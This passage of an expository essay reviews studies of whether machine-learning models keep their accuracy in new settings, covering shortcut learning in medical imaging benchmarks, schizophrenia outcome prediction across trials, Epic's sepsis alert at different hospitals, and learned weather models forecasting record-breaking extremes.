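An obvious objection is that a search through so many images could manufacture such a set. Every model makes some mistakes by chance, and a search could collect the images on which the better models happened to be unlucky. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore used 60% of the models for the search and 20% to tune it, and measured the final correlations on the remaining 20%. Chance mistakes by the first group would not recur in the last. They also compared the selected sets with random images and with the images that most models got wrong:

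| Number of X-rays | Selected by the search | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

This more detailed table gives −0.46 for 55,000 images instead of the −0.60 in the main text. The result holds whichever figure is right, because the correlation is strongly negative at 50,000 images. Random sets behave like the whole collection. The hardest images show at most a weak version of the effect, so general difficulty does not explain it. The effect weakened but did not disappear when the researchers searched with some families of network and tested with others.

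These controls make chance an unlikely explanation for the X-ray result, but they don't establish that a shortcut caused it. The five collections also differ in their labelling guidelines. If the fifth hospital system labels some borderline X-rays as normal and the other four label them as abnormal, the models that have best learned the usual convention will score worst on those images, even if they use no shortcut. The selected X-rays differed from the rest in some ways that are consistent with a shortcut, including how often they showed medical devices and certain disorders of the lining of the lungs, but these differences don't show which shortcut, if any, the models used.

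The evidence from tissue slides is weaker. For 60,000 patches from Camelyon17's fifth hospital, the search reached a correlation of −0.62, but the rank correlation for the same patches was +0.28. A few unusual networks probably account for the negative correlation. For 50,000 X-rays, the two measures agree, at −0.83 and −0.87. The search also can't find a large set in every dataset. When models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons were tested on sketches, it found only about 250 of 3,929 sketches on which the correlation was as low as −0.3.

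### Benchmarks without a harmful shortcut

Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show a tube. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a 2019 study in which a model learned to use the tube as a cue. Such a model could miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. If most X-rays of collapsed lungs at every test hospital come from treated patients, the model will pass at all of them. Adding one hospital with X-rays taken before treatment would test the model better than adding ten more hospitals of the same kind.

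*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* applies this point to benchmarks. A test can expose a model's reliance on a shortcut only if using the shortcut lowers accuracy in the new data. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper, explains that this can happen when the shortcut points to the wrong answer or becomes much less reliable. A small loss of reliability is not enough. With the coloured digits, going by colour is more accurate than going by shape as long as colour is right more than 75% of the time.

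When the condition holds, the accuracy-on-the-line pattern disappears, because relying on the shortcut raises a model's score at familiar hospitals and lowers its score at new ones. A clear upward line is therefore evidence that a benchmark does not meet the condition. Scores can also scatter for other reasons, such as having only ten test slides, so the lack of a line does not prove that the benchmark meets it.

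Most of the leading benchmarks fail. In Salaudeen and colleagues' experiments, all seven complete test sets, including the chest X-rays and both Camelyon17 hospitals, had correlations between 0.80 and 0.99. The coloured digits pass because their makers reversed the colours on purpose. It is unclear whether Camelyon17's fifth hospital passes, because the earlier study found no clear line among networks trained from scratch. The sets that OODSelect finds have the right pattern of scores, and Salaudeen and colleagues recommend testing on them separately. A sudden change such as a pandemic can also provide suitable tests, because it can alter who gets an X-ray and break old associations.

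As Salaudeen and Koyejo suggested, a lack of harmful shortcuts would help explain why ordinary training does so well on such benchmarks. It also means we can't use these benchmarks to test whether a specialised method helps against such shortcuts.

Benchmarks that fail the condition still measure how well models handle unfamiliar inputs. *OoD Bench* (2022) separates that problem from changes in the correlation between features and answers, and finds that methods that do well on one have limitations on the other. A new stain can lower a network's score by more than 20 points whether or not any shortcut has reversed, and a hospital needs to know that before buying the network. Some benchmark makers aim for this kind of test. *NICO++* (2023) describes it as an advantage that its pictures change a lot while the relation between pictures and labels changes little.

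There is also a case for letting models use some shortcuts. Wenzel and colleagues' results can be read as showing that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds on average in new conditions. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that relying on such a correlation can still harm particular groups of patients. In their X-ray experiment, models with better overall scores did worse on patients with disorders of the lining of the lungs.

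## Clinical predictions carried to new trials and hospitals

Antipsychotic drugs help some people with schizophrenia and do little for others, and doctors mostly find out who will benefit by trying the drugs. A program that predicted a patient's response could spare patients weeks of failed treatment. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such predictions carry over from one drug trial to another.

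The researchers chose five similar trials. Every patient had a diagnosis of schizophrenia and received either an antipsychotic or a placebo, and staff scored symptoms on the same 30-item scale at the start and after four weeks. Three of the trials enrolled adults, one enrolled teenagers and one enrolled older people. Outcomes were available for 1,513 patients in total. The programs used 217 predictors, including symptom scores, psychiatric history, blood tests and the treatment given, to predict remission, which means that eight core symptoms are mild at worst. The main method, an elastic net, adds up weighted predictors and penalises large weights, so predictors that contribute little get a weight at or near zero.

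| Test | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Reliably above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patients used in training | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients in the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients in another trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

For the second row, the researchers used cross-validation. They split a trial's patients into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, then repeated this until each part had been used for testing. The pattern was the same with other definitions of a good outcome and with a different kind of program. The programs averaged 54% in another trial, so PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024) understated their performance when it reported that they did not exceed 50%.

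The pooled test in the last row most directly tests whether training on varied conditions helps. A blood value might correlate with remission in one trial only because of how that trial's clinics chose their patients. If the other trials show no such link, programs trained on the pooled data should rely less on that value. The pooled programs also learned from at least 1,032 patients, more than twice as many as in any single trial. Yet they did no better on average than programs trained on one trial.

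Four training trials are few, though, and the five trials were hardly interchangeable. When the teenagers or the older adults were held out, a program had to extrapolate to ages that were rare in its training data. The tests were also imprecise. Only 24 of the 99 older adults went into remission, so chance can move balanced accuracy by more than 11 percentage points in either direction. Even in the largest trial, the margin of error is about 5 points, so a program with a true balanced accuracy of 0.54 would usually look no better than guessing.

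Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor results:

- Patients may differ too much between trials, because the diagnosis covers people at very different stages of illness.
- The trials may have recorded too little of what matters, such as patients' social circumstances, or enrolled too few people.
- Outcomes may depend on the context, such as how a trial recruits and treats its patients. Everyone in a trial shares that context, so a program trained on one trial can't learn its effect.

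They also give reasons to doubt two of these explanations. Predictions carried over poorly even between the most similar trials, so differences between patients are a less likely cause. Differences in context are also a less likely cause, because large companies ran the trials under careful protocols, and the context varied less than it would between ordinary clinics.

The scores suggest that the data were poor. The programs did 22 points better than guessing on the patients they had learned from. They lost 12 of those points on other patients in the same trial, where conditions had not changed, and only 6 more in a new trial.

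### Too many predictors

Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* that 217 predictors may have been too many for so few patients. In a sample of 1,200 patients, a useless predictor typically has a correlation of about 0.03 with the outcome by chance. Among 184 useless predictors, about nine will have a correlation stronger than 0.057. A program cannot easily distinguish these from real but weak predictors, so adding predictors can improve its score on the training patients while making its predictions for new patients worse.

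To test this explanation, they gathered 18 placebo-controlled trials of two antipsychotics, risperidone and paliperidone, with outcomes for 4,634 patients, including the five trials that Chekroud and colleagues had used. They kept only 33 predictors: the 30 symptom scores, age, sex, and whether the patient received a drug or a placebo. Then they mixed the patients from all 18 trials and randomly drew training and test sets of the same sizes as in the earlier pooled test. Because both sets came from the same mixture, differences between trials could no longer explain a poor score. Finally, they added simulated predictors unrelated to the outcome.

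| Program | 33 predictors | With useless predictors added |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 0.58 | 0.54 (184 added) |
| Random forest, which combines many decision trees | 0.61 | 0.53 (104 added) |

Useless predictors alone can therefore produce the 0.54 that Chekroud and colleagues found, but this doesn't prove that they did. The real extra predictors included psychiatric history and blood tests, some of which may be informative. Chance variation was also large enough that all five original elastic net results are compatible with either column of the table. The random forest results support the new explanation a little more, since two of the five were lower than expected without useless predictors.

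In a simulation by Hieronymus and colleagues, the performance of an elastic net depended heavily on the strength of the real predictors. They gave it data on 1,600 simulated patients, with 50 real predictors and 450 useless ones. When each real predictor correlated with the outcome at 0.15, the model reached 93% of the best possible performance. At 0.05, it reached 41%. They infer that ordinary trial data probably contain no strong, simple predictors of remission, because researchers would have found them by now.

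They then tested transfer between trials directly by combining five kinds of program, training them on 17 trials and testing them on the 18th, leaving out each trial in turn. They compared each score with the 95% range expected for random groups of patients of the same size. If a new trial were much harder than new patients from familiar trials, its score should fall below that range. Sixteen of the 18 scores fell within it. Even if trials made no difference, two or more scores would fall outside the range almost a quarter of the time. However, the ranges are wide for small trials, so this test could have missed moderate drops in score.

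The combined program also reached 0.68 on 1,508 patients from three further trials, compared with 0.63 on new patients from the original 18 trials. Outcomes in the three further trials may have been easier to predict, because there was no placebo group, far fewer patients dropped out, and slightly more went into remission. Hieronymus and colleagues consider even 0.68 far too low for clinical use. They also note that the predictions may have a trivial basis, because patients who start close to the cut-off for remission are more likely to reach it.

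### Weak skill and lost skill

The two studies suggest different remedies. The network that read tissue slides had real skill but lost it at the fifth hospital. Developers of such a program can train it in more varied settings or retrain it for each new one. The schizophrenia programs had little skill to begin with, although they scored well on the patients used to train them. Their developers need better predictors or more patients, and testing the programs in further settings will mostly confirm that they are weak.

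In *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025), Coutts, Mena and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2024 study, trained models on each of two trials and tested them on the other. The models used 91 predictors that both trials had recorded. The American trial had 594 people with long-standing schizophrenia. Their average age was 41, and 31% were in remission after three months. The European trial had 323 people in their first episode of psychosis. Their average age was 26, and 68% were in remission after three months.

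The table groups the results by the patients tested. The figures for programs trained on the same trial come from cross-validation.

| Patients tested | Prediction | Trained on the same trial | Trained on the other trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing illness | Remission (balanced accuracy) | 69.0% | 65.7% |
| First episode | Remission (balanced accuracy) | 62.4% | 63.5% |
| Long-standing illness | Symptom severity after three months (correlation) | 0.68 | 0.58 |
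| First episode | Symptom severity after three months (correlation) | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Long-standing illness | Percentage change in symptoms (correlation) | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| First episode | Percentage change in symptoms (correlation) | 0.23 | 0.20 |

In every row, a program trained on the other trial did almost as well as one trained on the same trial, or slightly better. The American program's correlation with symptom severity fell from 0.68 in its own trial to 0.40 in the European trial of first-episode patients. But a program trained on those first-episode patients reached only 0.44, so most of the drop occurred because they were harder to predict. The comparison is imperfect because the European programs had fewer patients to learn from.

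How well a program did depended far more on what it had to predict. Severity after three months is fairly predictable, partly because many patients' symptoms barely change. The American program's predictions of severity had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual values among patients whose symptoms changed by less than 20%, but 0.13 among those who got worse by more than that. The percentage change in symptoms is closer to what a doctor choosing a treatment wants to know, and the programs predicted it poorly wherever they were trained. Their predictions of whether symptoms would fall by at least a quarter were also weak and did not carry over to new settings.

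The American program also overestimated the risk that first-episode patients in the new setting would not go into remission. One might expect this, since remission was less than half as common where the program was trained.

Psychiatric models that start with more skill can lose some of it on a new sample. *Predicting conversion to psychosis using machine learning* mentions an earlier model that predicted which people at high risk would develop psychosis. Its accuracy fell from 85% on its training sample to 73% on an independent one. The change of sample may not explain the whole drop, since accuracy on the training sample tends to be too high.

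### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems released a program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour and alerts staff when the score is high. Epic developed it using more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. More than half of American hospitals use Epic's record-keeping software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the sepsis program.

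Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers, including Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, published an independent test on more than 38,000 stays at the university's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The tool raised an alert for nearly one patient in five but missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Malcom reports in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

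The new hospital may not be the only cause of this drop, because the researchers also changed the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases by billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh told Malcom that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients or hospitals.

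In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) used 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital and showed how much such choices matter by changing only which of the program's scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
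| Scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any sign that staff were treating sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of them came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The program used antibiotics as a predictor, so some of its apparent foresight probably came from doctors who already suspected sepsis. (It also had fewer data to work with early in a stay, which may account for part of the drop.)

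Doctors everywhere order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis. A model's reliance on those orders could therefore go unnoticed however many more hospitals it was tested at, if testers counted the scores in the same way. The same applies to a model that relies on chest tubes to identify collapsed lungs in X-rays.

Epic's sepsis model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In a review of several of Epic's prediction tools, the sepsis model's average AUC in independent tests was 0.65, according to TechTarget.

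Epic released a new version of its sepsis program in August 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company had changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus. Hospitals could now also retrain the program on their own past patients. Epic reported an AUC between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version during 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, all of which had retrained it. For each system, they found the alert threshold at which the program would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

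| Health system | AUC | Threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic's figures were fairly accurate this time. Performance matched or exceeded Epic's reported range at three of the four systems and fell just below it at the fourth. The new version beat the old one at every site. It remained useful, with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors appeared to suspect sepsis. But these results exclude up to 30% of sepsis cases at a site, because those cases began within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. The program cannot make reliable predictions for such patients.

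Much of the difference between the four systems probably comes from their patients. At Emory and MetroHealth, most sepsis cases began in the emergency department, where many other patients are only mildly ill and easy to tell apart from those with sepsis. At the two university hospitals, more cases began later, among patients who were already very ill. So, as with the first-episode patients, the AUC may be lower at Michigan because the task was harder, not because the program lost skill.

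Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without local retraining at three hospitals around Boston. They first gave each patient a single score, which was the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, about the same as at the retrained sites.

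They then judged the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues had obtained AUCs between 0.75 and 0.86 for individual predictions over 4 or 12 hours. The two teams calculated these figures differently, so the gap can't be attributed to local retraining alone.

After an alert, hospitals often silence further alerts about the same patient for some hours to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53. An early false alert could silence a later correct one. A program's results in tests without silencing may therefore be a poor guide to how it will perform with it.

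### What hospitals should ask for

Hospitals have traditionally looked for external validation, meaning tests on patients from elsewhere. In 2023 Youssef and colleagues argued that hospitals should rely instead on recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests the program on its own patients before using it and at intervals afterwards. Van Calster and colleagues argued in the same year that no prediction model is ever permanently validated, because its performance varies between places and over time.

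The sepsis results support testing the alert threshold locally. The thresholds at the other three systems average 34, and with that setting Michigan would have caught fewer than the intended 60% of cases. External results also give only a rough forecast of the AUC at the next hospital. The 95% prediction interval from the four systems, calculated as for the five invented sites earlier, runs from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1. A hospital can measure its own AUC by running the program silently for a few months, as the Boston hospitals did, and comparing the program's scores with what happened to the patients.

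Repeating the test matters because the program can change the data used to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics. Alerts may prompt staff to place more of these orders, which would make more of the alerts look correct. The researchers found no clear change in the rate of sepsis under this definition after the new version arrived, but the sites had already been using alerts from the old one.

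Local testing can be imprecise at small hospitals. A hospital with 50 sepsis cases a year might find that the program catches 30 of them, or 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. The hospital would need years to notice a moderate decline. Pooling cases from several hospitals gives a more precise estimate, but it applies to each hospital only if they are similar enough. Local testing also requires staff and money, and Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis programs without testing them locally.

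Chekroud and colleagues advise scepticism towards any prediction model that has not been tested on an independent sample. They also suggest testing a model on later patients from the setting where it was developed, as a practical way to avoid transferring it between clinics. Success on those patients would support using the model in that setting but not in a different one. Wong and colleagues likewise recommend that every hospital test Epic's new version locally, even after their own results from four health systems.

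Either kind of test can mislead if it counts the wrong outcome or the wrong predictions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the measured performance of a locally trained program varied substantially with the definition of sepsis, even within one health system. The worst result for Epic's first version, the AUC of 0.47, came from a single hospital, where researchers tested whether the program could warn doctors before they had begun to act.

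## Weather models and record-breaking weather

Forecasters can check millions of predicted values every week, in every climate and season, so weather models that learn from data have unusually long and varied test records. This makes them a good case for asking whether such a record still helps predict a model's performance when the weather is more extreme than before.

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each part will change. A learned model is a neural network trained on past weather. It typically predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its present state. Forecasters feed each prediction back in, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps. Learned models are usually trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF)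 that combines observations with a physics-based model. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that learned models generally depend on physics-based ones for their starting conditions too.

Learned weather models now do better than physics-based ones on most standard tests. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, report that the learned model GraphCast beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, on 90% of 1,380 measures. These measures mostly average over the whole globe and all days, and few of those days bring record-breaking weather.

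The training data contain no examples of weather that breaks a place's historical record, such as 41 °C in a town that has never been hotter than 40 °C. A physics-based model uses the same equations above and below 40 °C, although its approximations may get worse in extreme weather. A learned model must extrapolate unless it can use what it learned from similar weather elsewhere.

### Training without the strongest cyclones

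Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, made extreme storms unfamiliar on purpose. They trained a learned model called FourCastNet on five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979–2015:

- all the data
- the data without any moment when a strong tropical cyclone (Category 3 to 5) was active anywhere, which left out a quarter of the total
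- the data without a random quarter, but with every strong cyclone kept
- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

The researchers identified strong cyclones by a sea-level pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa), since stronger storms have lower pressure at the centre. They trained five copies of the model on each version, then tested the copies on 20 storms from 2018–2023 that reached Category 5, the highest category, with pressures below 970 hPa.

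Copies trained on all the data forecast these storms fairly well, though they slightly underestimated their strength. Copies trained with a random quarter of the data removed also did fairly well, so having less data was not a problem in itself. The copies trained without strong cyclones failed. In their forecasts, the pressure dropped to near 988 hPa, the edge of the training data, and then barely fell below 980 hPa. When the researchers started a forecast with a storm already past that edge, these copies predicted it would weaken. Schott and colleagues' image models similarly predicted sizes within the training range when shown unfamiliar sizes.

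Ordinary tests would not have revealed that one kind of copy would predict a moderate storm instead of a Category 5. All three kinds were about equally accurate on global weather, weak cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones.

Copies trained without strong cyclones from only one ocean basin did much better in that basin than copies trained without any strong tropical cyclones. They forecast strengthening for every Category 5 storm there, and many of the predicted pressures were well below 970 hPa. On 3 of 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as copies trained on all the data. The kind of storm mattered as well as its pressure. Even the data without strong tropical cyclones contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but those storms draw their energy from a different process and did not help.

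### A record storm in Dubai

Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that a storm in April 2024 brought 144 mm of rain to Dubai Airport in a day, about a year and a half's worth. In ERA5, the 12-hour total averaged over a box 100 km wide around the city peaked at 60 mm. GraphCast forecast 55 mm five days ahead, even though the highest value for that box in the training data was 33 mm.

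*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) considers two explanations. GraphCast might have extrapolated from weaker storms in Dubai to a stronger one. Or it might have learned from equally strong storms of the same type elsewhere and applied what it learned to Dubai, which the paper calls translocation. Many such storms had occurred between 20 and 50 degrees north.

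To test whether GraphCast had extrapolated from Dubai's own weaker storms or learned from similar storms elsewhere, researchers trained it further on altered data. They capped rainfall at 30 mm in the storms elsewhere and left the Dubai data unchanged. The rainfall forecast for the 2024 Dubai storm dropped to just over 30 mm, whereas the cap should have made no difference if GraphCast had extrapolated from Dubai's weaker storms. The altered model still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly, and its global accuracy hardly changed.

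This is good evidence that GraphCast relied on storms elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate, because the model learned from the altered data that storms of this type never bring more than 30 mm, which is false. The cyclone experiment did not have this problem, because it removed examples without adding false ones.

Models can also underpredict storms no stronger than those in their training data. GraphCast's training data included similar storms with up to 126 mm of rain in 12 hours, but its five-day forecasts for five later storms of 90 to 100 mm peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. FuXi, another learned model, forecast about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. The one-day forecast exceeded the local record, so FuXi could forecast a record amount. Its forecasts became smoother at longer range, and smoothing lowers peaks.

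### Records around the world

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues published the first global test of weather models on record-breaking weather. They looked for places on land where the temperature or wind in 2018 or 2020 broke the local record from 1979 to 2017. Messori and colleagues report 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind in 2020 alone. Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather, three learned models that each give a single forecast.

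The learned models mostly did better than HRES over all cases, but HRES did better on records of all three kinds at nearly every forecast range. The learned models underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much, and their errors were larger when the margin was wider. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a limited ability to extrapolate.

Results for single events are more mixed. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the American High Plains and lowered the temperature by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, learned models predicted the front's timing and position better than physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the learned models did not reproduce the sharp drop in temperature. Researchers who studied the front suspected that these models had picked up the usual speed of such fronts. That would have helped them predict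 the timing, which was typical, but not the extreme temperature drop.

### Why an average understates extremes

Three studies from October 2026 re-examine how learned models forecast extremes. Two argue that Zhang and colleagues' test could not show that the models fail to extrapolate, because they were trained to predict an average.

Small uncertainties about today's weather grow into a range of possible futures, and the average of those futures is the forecast with the lowest expected squared error. Suppose a storm will bring 100 mm of rain to one of two towns, with equal probability, and leave the other dry. If a forecast puts all the rain in one town, half the time it has no error. The other half, it is wrong by 100 mm in both towns, a total squared error of 20,000, so its expected squared error is 10,000. A forecast of 50 mm in each town always has a total squared error of 5,000. Training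 that minimises squared error therefore favours a forecast of moderate rain in both towns, even though that is not one of the possible outcomes.

The same thing happens with temperature. Suppose the possible temperatures for a day follow a bell curve with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. The best single forecast is 38 °C. The record is one standard deviation above the mean, so it will fall on about 16% of such days. When it does, the average temperature is

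38 + 2 × φ(1) / (1 − Φ(1)) ≈ 41 °C

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the share of its area to the left. An ideal forecast is therefore about 3 °C too low on the days when the record falls. If we count only days above 42 °C, the average is 42.7 °C and the same forecast is 4.7 °C too low. It also never predicts a record, although one falls on 16% of these days. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove the general result: for given information, an ideal average forecast is too low on days selected for being extreme, and raising the threshold can only keep the shortfall the same or increase it.

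So an ideal forecast of the average outcome would show all the faults that Zhang and colleagues reported. But this does not explain why HRES did better. A physics-based model that produced one possible future at random would predict a record on the right share of days, but mostly on the wrong days. On the days when the record was broken, its forecasts would still average 38 °C.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that on record-breaking days in 2022, the HRES forecast was above the average of ECMWF's other physics-based forecasts more than 80% of the time. They attribute this to HRES being a single run, which is not pulled towards the average. But a single forecast picked at random would be above the average only about half the time, so HRES probably had some other advantage, such as its finer grid or its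 close relation to the data used to check it.

Selecting extreme days also rewards exaggeration. The Brier score, a common measure for probability forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For the days in the example, it gives:

| Forecast chance of a record | Score when the record falls | Score when it does not | Average over all such days |
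|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 16% | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

If we count only the days when the record was broken, the best forecaster is one who always predicts a record, even though forecasting the correct probability of 16% scores best over all days.

### Forecasts that cover a range of futures

Newer learned models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible futures. ECMWF also makes a physics-based ensemble by running its model 50 times from slightly different starting conditions. If 8 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the forecast probability of breaking it is 16%.

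Van Velthoven and colleagues compared this ensemble with four learned ones (ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini) over land in 2022. They took the record for each place and calendar month from ERA5 data for 1979–2021. Their main score adds up errors in the forecast probabilities, but only for values beyond a threshold u, such as the record:

score = ∫ from u to ∞ of [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz

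F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, and the second term is 1 if the actual value x is no higher than z and 0 otherwise. The score includes every day, so it penalises both false alarms and missed records. The researchers also raised the threshold above the record, measuring the increase in standard deviations of that month's highest value across years. The table shows how much lower (better) the learned models' scores were than the physics-based ensemble's.

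| Forecast | Threshold at the record | Two standard deviations beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, 2 days ahead | 18–34% | 55–62% |
| Heat, 10 days ahead | 2–10% | 26–46% |
| Cold, 2 days ahead | 34–41% | 20–42% |

The learned models' advantage for heat grew beyond the record, whereas we would expect it to shrink if the models broke down there. The results for wind were weaker. In forecasts two days ahead, three models beat the physics-based ensemble by 16% to 19% at the record. In forecasts ten days ahead, two of the three were about 5% worse than the ensemble at two standard deviations beyond the record. GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, was worse than the ensemble for wind throughout.

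Part of the growing advantage for heat comes from the physics-based ensemble's mistakes. Two days ahead, the ensemble forecast heat two standard deviations beyond the record about eight times as often as such heat occurred. There were only 28 such cases, and some may belong to the same heatwave. Even at the record itself, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage for heat came from days when no record fell. On days when a record did fall, its forecasts were slightly worse than the ensemble's by a standard measure. Avoiding false alarms is a skill, but it doesn't show that a model predicts record heat well when it occurs. The evidence for cold is stronger, because in forecasts made two days ahead, all four models also did better than the ensemble when cold two standard deviations beyond the record occurred.

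Wessel and colleagues studied record heat in the same year on a finer grid, up to five days ahead. They tested WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, a version of GenCast for everyday forecasting. Three days ahead, their Brier scores for records were 24% and 21% better than those of the physics-based ensemble. Depending on the forecast range, 39–45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

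A simple statistical correction, fitted to the physics-based model's past errors, reduced its share of such misses to 9–16%. Many of its misses therefore came from correctable faults, such as ensemble forecasts that were too close together. The corrected ensemble still had worse Brier scores than the learned models.

The third study, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), tested learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. It measured how much probability each model gave to the places where each storm went. FGN, the method behind WeatherNext 2, beat the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be compared, and GenCast beat it on 78%. On 106 storms from 2021–2023, an earlier version of GenCast won on 68% and FourCastNet 3 won on 58%.

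The learned models predicted cyclone strength less well. In 2025, FGN and GenCast both tended to underestimate the highest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed closer to the reference data. A cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare, so good path forecasts are weak evidence that a model can handle cyclones of unfamiliar strength.

### When the reference data decide the winner

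A thermometer doesn't measure a whole grid cell, so researchers usually check forecasts against a reconstruction of the weather. Besides ERA5, they often use HRES-fc0, the state of the atmosphere at the start of each HRES forecast. In recent years, HRES-fc0 has come from newer versions of the ECMWF model than ERA5 uses, with a grid spacing of about 9 km instead of ERA5's 31 km.

Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the single-forecast models on records in 2020. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) of two-day forecasts on days when ERA5 showed a record. For each kind of weather, the columns differ only in the data used to measure the error.

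| Model | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against HRES-fc0 (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against HRES-fc0 (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

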